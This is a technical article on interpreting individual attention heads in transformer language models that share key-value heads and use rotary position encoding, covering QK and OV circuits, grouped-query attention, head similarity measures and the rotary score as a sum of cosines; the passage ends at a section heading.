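# Interpreting individual attention heads in models with shared key-value heads and rotary position encoding

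## Attention heads, shared keys and values, and rotary position encoding

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, based on its weights and internal activations. Much of this work on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, focuses on individual attention heads, which move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Researchers have found heads with recognisable functions, such as always attending to the preceding word. They developed most of their methods on GPT-2 (2019) and similar small models. In most newer open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), several heads share the same keys and values, and the model encodes word order by rotating vectors. Both differences from GPT-2 affect every head.

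### What a head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector. Every layer adds to that vector, and the running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each component reads from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one number, a logit, for each possible next token.

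A layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, leaving aside the normalisation step that rescales it first. Each head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These vectors are short. Their length $d_h$, the head size, is often 64 or 128, against hundreds or thousands of dimensions for the stream. The head then gives every pair of query position $i$ and key position $j$ a score, the dot product of the two vectors divided by a constant:

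$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sum runs only over positions up to $i$ because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. The weights always add up to one, so a head must attend to some token even if no earlier token matches the query.

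Finally, the head averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to the size of the residual stream with an output matrix, giving $o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. Textbooks usually describe this step as concatenating the results of all heads and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting this matrix into one block per head is equivalent, so each head can be treated as a separate unit that adds its own output to the stream.

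### The QK matrix and the OV matrix

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the score and the output makes all three disappear:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the head using the same two matrices. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes when it attends there. Both matrices are square and as wide as the residual stream, but they have low rank because each factors through the head's $d_h$ dimensions.

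Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the QK and OV circuits separately. If we run an attention-only model once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. All the nonlinearity is in the attention weights, which the QK circuit alone produces.

Single heads were readable because both matrices are products of weights and do not change from one text to the next, so an analyst can study a head before running any text through it. In a one-layer model, these matrices reveal much of what a head does. With $W_E$ for the matrix that embeds tokens and $W_U$ for the unembedding, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ holds the score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ holds the effect of attending to any token on the logit of any other. With a vocabulary of about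 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to read in full, but the largest often make sense. Some heads, for instance, attended from the fragment "R" back to the whole word "Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph".

Elhage and colleagues also looked for a summary statistic to replace searching through matrix entries. If an OV matrix copies, attending to a token should raise that token's logit, which shows up as positive eigenvalues in the expanded matrix. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models copied to a significant degree. They considered the statistic strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it supposedly copies.

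The same analysis covers position in GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector at the input. Each $x_i$ therefore contains a token part and a position part, and one QK matrix acts on both. An analyst can check whether a first-layer head prefers, say, the previous position by multiplying the QK matrix by position vectors on both sides. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained for the founding work on head-level analysis instead added sinusoidal position vectors just before the query and key projections. Their technical notes mention that this choice avoided the "distorted QK matrices" of rotary encoding.

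The method was incomplete even for the older design. These results come from models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks (the other main component of a transformer layer). From the second layer on, the residual stream also carries the output of earlier heads, and a QK matrix can match on that output as well as on the tokens. In the two-layer model, a first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token and wrote information about it into the stream at each position. Some second-layer heads read this information into their keys, so they could find positions whose preceding token matched the current token. Multiplying their QK matrices by token embeddings alone would not have shown this.

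### Names for recurring heads

Heads with similar behaviour turn up in many models, and the literature has names for them:

- A previous-token head attends to the token directly before the current one.
- An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it there, and raises the logit of that token.
- A retrieval head attends to the relevant passage somewhere in a long context and copies from it into the answer.
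- A name-mover head attends to a name earlier in the text and raises that name's logit, as when a model completes "Anna and Tom came in, and Tom gave the keys to".
- An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of many heads' attention whatever it is.

A positional head, such as a previous-token head, attends to tokens based only on their position, while a content head, such as a name-mover head, attends to tokens based only on what they are. Many heads use both position and content.

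Raw attention patterns are easiest to misread at attention sinks. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads attend to the first token when there was no earlier match. The value vectors at such positions tend to be short, so the head's output is small despite the large attention weight. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector before plotting it.

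### Sharing keys and values

In the original design, multi-head attention (MHA), each head has its own query, key and value weights. In later designs, heads have separate query weights but share key and value weights, so we need to distinguish two kinds of head. A query head is one set of query weights, with its own attention pattern and output weights. A KV head is one set of key and value weights. Query heads that use the same KV head form a group. Here, "head" alone means a query head.

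One pair of formulas covers all the designs. Take a layer with $H$ query heads, numbered from 0, and $G$ KV heads, and let $g(h)$ be the KV head that query head $h$ uses:

$$s^{h}_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q^{h} x_i)^\top (W_K^{g(h)} x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad o^{h}_i = W_O^{h} \sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, W_V^{g(h)} x_j$$

In MHA, $G = H$ and $g(h) = h$, so each query head has its own KV head "with unique weights" (*MLKV*, 2024). In multi-query attention (MQA), $G = 1$ and every query head uses the same keys and values. Grouped-query attention (GQA) covers the cases in between. Implementations usually group neighbouring heads, so $g(h) = \lfloor hG/H \rfloor$. With 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, query heads 0 to 3 use KV head 0, query heads 4 to 7 use KV head 1, and so on. Each query head still has a QK matrix and an OV matrix, but all heads in a group share one factor of each, which weakens the claim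 that they are separate units.

Models share KV heads to reduce memory traffic when generating text. A model generates one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the KV cache. At every step the processor loads the whole cache from memory. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, calculated how much memory traffic this causes for each arithmetic operation. For MHA the ratio grows as $n/d + 1/b$, where $n$ is the length of the text, $d$ the width of the model and $b$ the number of texts processed at once. Chips can do arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than they can fetch numbers, so once the ratio comes near 1, loading the cache limits the speed. A larger batch shrinks the second term, and sharing one KV head among all $H$ heads divides the first by $H$.

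Shazeer tested MQA on an English-to-German translation model with 8 heads per layer, and widened the feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter count at 211 million. The decoder's time per generated token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5 on the development set. He also tried using fewer or smaller heads instead, at the same parameter count, and those models scored between 25.8 and 26.2, which suggests that separate queries contribute more to a model's quality than separate keys and values.

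MQA has drawbacks at larger scale. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) reported in *GQA* that models trained with it from scratch had frequent loss spikes and diverged when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. Larger models also tend to have more heads, so using a single KV head is a larger reduction for them. As a compromise, they kept a few KV heads. They started from T5 XXL, an existing MHA model, averaged the key and value matrices within each group, and continued training for 5% of the original number of steps.

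| T5 XXL variant | Seconds per sample | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MHA | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| GQA, 8 KV heads | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| MQA | 0.24 | 46.6 |

A model with eight KV heads recovered most of the lost quality and ran at close to the speed of a model with one. This evidence is narrower than GQA's later popularity might suggest, because Ainslie and colleagues tested only encoder-decoder models and did not train a GQA model of this size from scratch for comparison.

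### Rotary position encoding

Without position encoding, a score depends only on the two vectors being compared, and order enters only through the causal mask. This is called NoPE. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary position encoding (RoPE) in *RoFormer*. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls RoPE the most common strategy for models with MHA or GQA.

RoPE acts on the query and the key after the head has computed them and before it takes their dot product. The $d_h$ numbers of each vector fall into $d_h/2$ pairs, and each pair gives a point in a plane, a rotary plane. At position $m$ the model turns the point in plane $t$ by the angle $m\theta_t$, where

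$$\theta_t = b^{-2t/d_h}, \qquad t = 0, 1, \ldots, d_h/2 - 1$$

The frequency $\theta_t$ is the rotation angle in radians per token, and the constant $b$ (not the batch size above) is the base. The rotation does not change the vector's length (*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, 2026).

Suppose a query stands at position 10 and a key at position 7. In the fastest plane, which turns by 1 radian per token, the query turns by 10 radians and the key by 7, so the angle between them shifts by 3. At positions 110 and 107 the shift is again 3. A dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, so the score is the same in both places. With $R_m$ for the rotation of all planes at position $m$, and $\Delta = i - j$ for the distance from query to key:

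$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j = q_i^\top R_{-\Delta}\, k_j$$

The absolute positions have dropped out.

The planes rotate at widely different frequencies. With a head size of 128 and a base of 10,000, the fastest plane completes a full turn in a little over 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Raising the base to 500,000 doesn't change the fastest plane but lengthens the slowest turn to about 2.6 million tokens. The slow planes therefore hardly rotate within an ordinary text, so a query and key that match in those planes still match when they are far apart.

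A rotary head does not necessarily favour nearby tokens. Su and colleagues listed as an advantage of RoPE that the dependency between tokens decays with distance, and many later papers repeated this. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) convincingly dispute it in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* The decay appears if every query and key is the same constant vector, which is not what trained models produce. For random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. In the same study, they found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google.

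RoPE replaces a head's fixed QK matrix with a family of matrices $W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta} W_K$, one for each distance, but leaves the OV matrix unchanged. The score formula in *CRoPE* (2026) shows the rotation between the query weights and the key weights. Values are not rotated. *Translution* (2025) describes RoPE step by step, and in its account the head computes values directly from its input, without using position. A head that attends to a given vector therefore writes the same thing at any distance. RoPE also adds nothing to the residual stream, so models that use it lack the position vectors that an analyst of GPT-2 could multiply into the QK matrix.

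Software normally stores keys in the cache after rotating them, to avoid repeating work, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* describes. Comparing cached keys across positions can therefore mislead, because the keys already carry different rotations.

### Typical configurations

The two designs are independent, and models combine them differently. In the table below, the number and size of Gemma 7B's heads and the base of Meta's Llama 3 models come from Barbero and colleagues. The other entries come from the developers' published configuration files. Head counts are per layer.

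| Model | Query heads | KV heads | Query heads per group | Head size | Rotary base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 1 | 64 | none (learned position vectors) |
| Gemma 7B | 16 | 16 | 1 | 256 | 10,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8 | 4 | 128 | 500,000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32 | 8 | 4 | 128 | 1,000,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 150,000 |

For each token, a layer of Llama 3.1 8B stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers in the cache. It would store 8,192 if every query head had its own KV head. Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss rescale some of the rotary frequencies for long texts, so an analyst has to read the rescaling setting as well as the base.

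Gemma 7B uses rotary position encoding (RoPE) but does not share key-value heads between query heads. A finding about its heads can show what RoPE does, but it needs to be checked separately in models with grouped key-value heads. Barbero and colleagues ran such a check on Llama 3.1 8B, a grouped model, and report consistent results.

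## Deciding what counts as one head when keys and values are shared

In GPT-2, every query head has its own KV head, so "head 7" names one attention pattern and one set of keys and values. In a grouped model, "head 7" could mean a query head, the KV head it uses, or the whole group. The choice of unit determines how many components a layer has, which of them an experiment changes, and which similarity scores are informative.

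### What a query head keeps and what it shares

Each query head in a group has its own query weights, attention pattern and output weights, so two heads in the same group can attend to different tokens from the same position.

The shared key weights limit what these patterns can depend on. Leaving out the rotation for now, we can regroup the score:

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{(W_K^\top q_i^h)^\top x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

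*Retrieval from Within* (2026) uses this rearrangement for T5Gemma2, a grouped encoder-decoder model. The vector $W_K^\top q_i^h$ has as many dimensions as the residual stream, and the score is its dot product with the stream at token $j$. For every head in the group, this vector lies in the same subspace, which has at most $d_h$ dimensions. If the stream represents a property of a token entirely outside that subspace, no head in the group can use that property to score the token. The heads can still differ within the subspace. For example, if one head's query is the negative of another's, the two heads rank the earlier tokens in opposite orders. Rotary encoding doesn't change the subspace, because the model rotates keys only after multiplying by $W_K$.

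The query heads in a group also share a value vector of $d_h$ numbers for each token, but they can write it to different parts of the residual stream. *BELT* (2026), a method for compressing the KV cache, therefore treats a group's output as one sum over its query heads, with a single value matrix.

### Counting dimensions in Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of width 4,096 and, in each layer, 32 query heads and 8 KV heads of size 128. The table compares the limits for one of its layers with those for an MHA layer of the same width.

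| Upper limit for one layer | MHA, 32 KV heads | Llama 3 8B, 8 KV heads |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions from which queries read | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Dimensions from which keys read | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Dimensions from which values read | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Rank of the joint OV matrix when four heads (in Llama, one group) attend to one token | 512 | 128 |

The value matrix of one KV head has 128 rows, so eight of these matrices together read from at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 dimensions. This leaves at least 3,072 dimensions that the layer's values don't read. If an earlier component writes only into those dimensions, attention in this layer cannot move the information to another position. A later layer may still move it, because its value weights are different.

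For the last row, suppose that all four heads of a group put their full attention on token $j$. Together they write

$$(W_O^1 + W_O^2 + W_O^3 + W_O^4)\, W_V\, x_j$$

When four heads share a value matrix and attend to the same token $x_j$, $W_V$ first reduces $x_j$ to 128 numbers, so the heads' combined map has rank at most 128, whatever their output matrices are. Partial attention only multiplies each output matrix by a weight, which doesn't change this limit. In MHA, the combined map would be $W_O^1 W_V^1 + \dots + W_O^4 W_V^4$, with a rank of up to 512. For that token, the four heads that share $W_V$ are equivalent to one head whose output matrix is a weighted sum of theirs, and their contributions can cancel. If they attend to four different tokens, the group can carry 512 numbers in total, but still only 128 from each token.

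These are upper limits, and MHA models may not use all of this capacity. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) examined the query and key weights of MHA heads and found that heads learn to focus on the same subspaces even though nothing forces them to. In practice, sharing KV heads probably reduces the capacity that models use by less than the factor of four in the table.

An experiment by Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Head Attention*, also suggests that the dimension limit is not the main problem. At 1.7 billion parameters, going from 8 KV heads to 2 lowered quality by 1.00%, which they attribute to less diverse attention. They then trained a model with 2 KV heads and two sets of extra linear maps, one acting on the queries in each group and the other mixing the heads' outputs. After training, these maps fold into the ordinary query and output weights, leaving a standard grouped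 model with 2 KV heads. It averaged 54.50 on eight benchmarks, against 54.09 for the model with 8 KV heads. The margin is small, but evidently a layer whose values read only 256 dimensions can have good weights that ordinary training didn't reach.

### Composition between heads

Heads in different layers work together when a later head reads what an earlier one wrote. The information can enter the later head through its query, key or value, and Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. In a grouped model, only Q-composition is specific to one query head.

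A previous-token head writes the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream. If a later KV head's key weights read the subspace containing this information, it becomes part of the key for all four query heads that share that KV head. One of them may use it to act as an induction head. The other three may have queries orthogonal to it, in which case it doesn't affect their attention scores. A strong K-composition link is therefore evidence that the information is available to the group, but an analyst has to examine the queries to find out which heads use it.

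Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, give an example of how the unit changes along a circuit. They studied how Qwen3-1.7B, a grouped model, chooses between pronouns. Given "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the model tends to continue with "them". They compared sentences like this with versions that have "her bike" in place of "her sister". Query heads 12 and 13 of layer 23 had the strongest effect on the choice. Replacing the query at the last token with its counterpart from the "bike" sentence had no effect. Replacing the key and value vectors at the second noun in the same way strongly reduced the probability of "them", so the relevant information was in the shared keys and values.

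Next they looked for the source of the information in that value vector and found several KV heads in layers 15 to 21. A KV head has no attention pattern, so they had to interpret these through the attached query heads. Head 9 of layer 17 had the strongest effect, and it attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". The analysis went from query heads to KV heads and back to query heads.

The published configuration of Qwen3-1.7B gives 16 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer. Query heads 12 and 13 therefore both use KV head 6, and whatever earlier layers write into its keys and values reaches both.

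### Choosing the unit

| Unit | Number in Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Query head | 1,024 | Where does attention go? What does this head add to the stream or to a logit? |
| KV head | 256 | What does the model store about a token? Which earlier components affect it? |
| Group | 256 | What changes if a cached key or value changes? How much can these heads carry together? |

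Query heads suit most questions about function, because a layer's attention output is still an exact sum over query heads. An analyst can therefore assign a head's direct effect on a logit without dividing up a shared remainder. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) uses this decomposition for grouped models, as Elhage and colleagues did for MHA. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects in Qwen3-1.7B on a long-context retrieval task and found that, within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many contributed almost nothing. A single figure per group could hide such differences.

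The KV head is a suitable unit for studying what a model stores. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied what vision-language models keep about an image in their cached keys and values. One of their models, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, has 28 layers with 28 query heads and 4 KV heads each, which gives 112 sets of values to examine instead of 784. When they used the values alone to pick out objects in images, performance rose over the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped steeply. They also compared keys across 1,000 images and found 42 KV heads whose keys hardly varied from one image to the next. Blocking text tokens from attending to such keys in the last ten layers raised the model's score on POPE, a test for hallucinated objects, from 78.1 to 81.2.

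Liu and colleagues write that sharing "greatly simplifies the analysis of attention heads". This is right for their questions about what a layer stores, since they could measure what a value contains, or how much a key varies, without looking at any query. But sharing makes it harder to tell which head is responsible for using what is stored. Each layer still has 28 attention patterns, and blocking a key blocks it for all seven query heads that use it, so the POPE result can't show which of the seven had been causing the errors. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) likewise stresses that ablating one KV head disrupts every query head that shares it.

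Groups matter most for the cache. The software can free the memory for a token's key and value only when every query head in the group can do without them, as Go and Park point out. They also derive what happens when it does. Let $z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h v_j$ be head $h$'s average of the values. Removing token $j$ and renormalising the remaining weights changes this average by

$$\Delta z_i^h = \frac{a_{ij}^h}{1 - a_{ij}^h}\,(z_i^h - v_j)$$

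The change differs between heads because their attention weights differ. To score a token for the whole group, Go and Park multiply each head's change by that head's output matrix and add the lengths of the results. This sum is an upper bound on the change in the group's output because the separate changes can partly cancel.

Work on efficient inference often labels whole groups of heads, and these labels are easy to misread as findings about single heads. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) scores each query head from its own query weights and the shared key weights, averages the scores within the group, and gives every head in the group the same label. An average of 0.3 could come from four heads at 0.3, or from one head at 0.9 and three at 0.1. *Predict, Reuse, and Repair* (2026) averages the queries themselves, arguing that a separate selection for each query head is "ill-defined when heads in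 a group disagree". This can lose even more information, because two opposite queries average to zero. Before relying on a list of, say, retrieval heads in a grouped model, readers may want to check whether each query head was measured separately.

*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) presents a fine-tuning method that updates only some heads, and it converts the selected query heads into a list of distinct KV heads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 query heads and 4 KV heads per layer, so seven query heads selected in one layer could share a single KV head or use all four. Because a seven-head circuit is a different finding in each case, papers should report both the number of query heads and the number of distinct KV heads they use.

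### Whether heads in a group have similar roles

The architecture doesn't force query heads in a group to behave alike, though some researchers expect them to. *Optimised Grouped-Query Attention Mechanism for Transformers* (2024) argues that heads with similar keys and values probably focus on comparable aspects of the input. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) gives limits on how many earlier tokens a group selects in total when each query head selects a fraction of them. If four heads each select 10% of the tokens, the group may select as little as 10% or as much as 40%. Where real models fall in this range has to be measured.

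*Beyond Uniform Query Distribution* (2024) provides the most direct measurement, made in vision transformers. With grouped attention, heads in the same group had highly similar outputs, while in MHA no head's output closely resembled any other's. I would put limited weight on this because part of the similarity may come from how it was measured.

All heads in a group average the same value vectors, so their outputs before the output matrices are applied can look alike even when their attention patterns differ. In MHA, each head has its own value coordinates, so two heads with the same function can look unrelated. Comparing attention patterns would avoid both problems.

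Heads can also be similar for reasons unrelated to sharing. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) measured how much the attention distributions of each pair of heads differed in BERT, an MHA model, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Heads in the same layer often had fairly similar distributions. *ProxyAttn* (2025) uses a few representative heads to estimate which parts of a long text matter to all the others. For a Llama model, one representative was enough for all 32 heads on a retrieval benchmark with 128,000-token inputs, so the similarity extended across groups. A Qwen model with seven query heads per KV head needed about four. Similarity within groups is therefore evidence about sharing only if it exceeds the similarity between groups in the same layer.

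A model's history can also matter. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) converts MHA models to GQA by searching for the grouping that puts heads with the most similar keys or values together. In a model converted this way, heads in the same group are similar partly because of the conversion.

Tripathi and Kumar (2026), in *Grouped Query Experts*, provide indirect evidence on whether query heads that share a KV head are redundant. They trained models of 250 million parameters with 16 query heads and 8 KV heads, in which a router picks one of the two query heads in each group for every token. With an additional head that is always active, this model averaged 56.04 on three benchmarks, against 55.86 for a model that always uses all 16. So a token rarely seems to need both heads of a group. This could be because the two heads are near copies or because they specialise in different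 tokens. Usage counts can't show which, because the training also pushed the router to use the heads about equally often.

Heads 12 and 13 in the pronoun circuit have overlapping but not identical attention patterns. From the last token, both attend to the two people that "them" would refer to. Head 13 also attends strongly from "and" to the first person.

None of this justifies treating a group as one head. A better test would compare attention patterns within and between groups on the same texts. A layer of Llama 3 8B has enough pairs of query heads for this, with 48 of its 496 pairs within groups and 448 between them. The stage of processing also matters. Go and Park ranked heads by how strongly they attended to a single token of the prompt, and the ranking at the last prompt token correlated at only 0.58 with the ranking over the whole answer.

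### Similarity of weights within a group

Comparing weights needs no input texts, but standard measures break down for shared weights. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the subspaces of the residual stream that heads read from and write to. For two subspaces of dimension $m$, with orthonormal bases as the columns of $U$ and $U'$, the projection kernel is

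$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_t = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

The $\theta_t$ are principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The kernel is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and $m$ for identical ones. If both subspaces are spanned by axes from one orthogonal set, the kernel equals the number of axes they share. For random subspaces of a stream of width $d$, it is about $m^2/d$, which is 5.3 for GPT-2 small and 4 for Llama 3 8B.

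Comparing an earlier head's output weights with a later head's query, key or value weights gives an estimate of composition. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether high scores identify heads that earlier work had linked to the name-completion task, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. In GPT-2 small, their kernel score averaged 0.395 and the composition score of Elhage and colleagues averaged 0.265. The composition score measures the size of the product of two heads' matrices relative to the sizes of the matrices themselves. In Qwen2-0.5B, a grouped model, the kernel score averaged 0.251 and the composition score 0.190.

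Within a group, the kernel between two heads' key weights, or between their value weights, is exactly $m$ because the script compares a matrix with itself. Llama 3's implementation repeats each KV projection to match the number of query heads, as *LatentLLM* (2025) describes, so code written for MHA gets 32 key matrices and runs without an error. A heat map of key similarity then shows eight 4 × 4 blocks at the maximum value, which look like clusters of heads with the same function.

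Scores between layers have a related problem, because the query heads in a group share keys and an earlier head's output therefore has the same kernel with the keys of each one. Qwen2-0.5B has 14 query heads and 2 KV heads per layer, so each such score appears seven times, and a list of the 20 strongest links may contain only three distinct ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues noticed many such ties in this model and left it out of their search for hub heads, which have strong links to many other heads. They caution that the method assumes MHA.

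The ties disappear if the analyst computes key and value scores once per KV head, and query and output scores once per query head. The composition score can then help distinguish heads within a group. It uses the full QK matrix, including each head's own query weights, so it generally differs between heads that share keys. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, however, a few directions with large weights can dominate the score.

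Sharing keys also makes it easier to compare the query weights of heads in the same group. *Multi-Head Attention* warns against comparing the query weights of two MHA heads directly. Rotating a head's query and key weights together leaves all its scores unchanged, so two heads can have identical scores and very different query weights. Heads in a group share fixed key weights, so rotating one head's queries alone would change its scores. Differences between the query matrices in a group therefore correspond to real differences in how the heads score tokens. The comparison has to use the matrices themselves, since two heads can read their queries from the same subspace, with a kernel of $m$, and still turn the same token into different queries.

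## Writing out a head's attention score under rotary encoding

Comparing the query matrices of a group leaves out the rotation. With the rotation included, the score for a given query and key is a sum of cosines, one for each rotary plane, that depend on the distance between the query's and key's positions.

### The score as a sum of cosines

The model rotates each plane separately, so we can compute the score plane by plane and add the results. Before rotation, the query in plane $t$ has length $|q^{(t)}|$ and angle $\alpha_t$, and the key has length $|k^{(t)}|$ and angle $\beta_t$.

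Rotation adds $i\theta_t$ to the query's angle and $j\theta_t$ to the key's, so the angle between the two points becomes $\alpha_t - \beta_t + (i-j)\theta_t$. Their dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of this angle.

Adding up the planes, with $\Delta = i-j$ as before, gives

$$s(\Delta) = \sum_{t=0}^{d_h/2-1} A_t \cos(\theta_t \Delta + \varphi_t), \qquad A_t = \frac{|q^{(t)}|\,|k^{(t)}|}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \varphi_t = \alpha_t - \beta_t$$

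Barbero and colleagues write the score as the same sum over planes. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on compressing the KV cache, gives the cosine form. The two tokens determine the amplitude $A_t$ and the phase $\varphi_t$, and the model's configuration fixes the frequency $\theta_t$.

A plane contributes most when the rotation cancels the phase, at a distance of $(\beta_t - \alpha_t)/\theta_t$ tokens. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás et al., 2025) points out that this distance depends on what the tokens are. If two tokens' keys differ in phase by half a radian, their peaks lie half a token apart in a plane that turns by 1 radian per token, and 50 tokens apart in a plane that turns by 0.01 radians per token.

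To get back to weight matrices, we substitute $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and $k_j = W_K x_j$. Let $W_Q^{(t)}$ and $W_K^{(t)}$ be the two rows of each matrix that produce plane $t$, and let $J$ be a rotation by 90 degrees. Then

$$W_{QK}(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta} W_K = \sum_t \left[\cos(\theta_t\Delta)\, W_Q^{(t)\top} W_K^{(t)} - \sin(\theta_t\Delta)\, W_Q^{(t)\top} J\, W_K^{(t)}\right]$$

The matrix for every distance is a weighted sum of the same fixed matrices, two per plane, and the distance changes only the weights. A head of size 128 has 64 planes and therefore 128 fixed matrices.

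At distance 0 the sines are zero and the sum is the static QK matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$. The only token at distance 0 from a query is the query's own token, so a table of static scores for pairs of different words describes a distance at which those pairs never occur. The table is still a good approximation at short distances for a head that relies on slow planes, because their cosines hardly change over those distances. For a head that relies on fast planes, it can be badly wrong even at distance 1.

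Some models, such as Qwen2.5, also add bias vectors to queries and keys. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete et al., 2026) places the biases inside the rotation, $q_i = R_i(W_Q x_i + b_Q)$, and derives the single-matrix form only when the biases are zero. With biases, the score still depends on position only through distance, but it has extra terms that an analyst would miss by multiplying only the weight matrices. One of them, $b_Q^\top R_{-\Delta}\, b_K$, is the same for every pair of tokens at a given distance.

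### An example with two planes

As an example, a head has only two planes. The fast plane turns by 1 radian per token and has an amplitude of 1. Its key is 1 radian ahead of its query, so it contributes $\cos(1-\Delta)$. The slow plane turns by 0.01 radian per token. Its key and query point in the same direction with an amplitude of 3, as they might when the key belongs to a word the head attends to, so it contributes $3\cos(0.01\Delta)$.

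| Distance | Fast plane | Slow plane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 3.00 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.00 | 3.54 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 2.99 | 3.95 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| 314 | 0.40 | −3.00 | −2.60 |

The fast plane alone cannot isolate the previous token. It peaks there, but it is almost as high at distance 7, because 6 radians is nearly a full turn, and it reaches 0.9998 at distance 45.

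Adding planes helps because each one repeats at a different distance. With a head size of 128 and a base of 10,000, the next two planes turn by 0.866 and 0.750 radians per token. Suppose the key is ahead by one token's rotation in all three planes, each with an amplitude of 1. The sum is then 3.00 at distance 1, 1.21 at distance 7 and 1.91 at distance 45. But it reaches 2.72 at distance 51, so a sharp previous-token head needs larger amplitudes or more planes.

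The slow plane can't distinguish neighbouring positions, since its contribution changes by less than 0.001 between distances 1 and 2. This makes it useful for matching content over short stretches of text. By distance 100, though, the contribution from a match has fallen by almost half, and beyond distance 157 it is negative. At distance 314, a matching word scores lower than a word that doesn't match at all.

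The fast plane can also be used to test analysis code, because sign conventions differ between papers. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the rotation with the opposite sign from Barbero and colleagues. Mixing the two conventions turns $\cos(1-\Delta)$ into $\cos(1+\Delta)$, which is −0.42 at the previous token and 0.96 at distance 5, so a previous-token head would appear to attend five tokens back. Software also differs in which dimensions form a plane. Some code pairs neighbouring dimensions, while Hugging Face's code for Llama pairs dimension $t$ with dimension $t + d_h/2$. Comparing a few scores computed from the formula with the model's own scores before the softmax can catch either mistake.

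### Separating the average from the token-specific part

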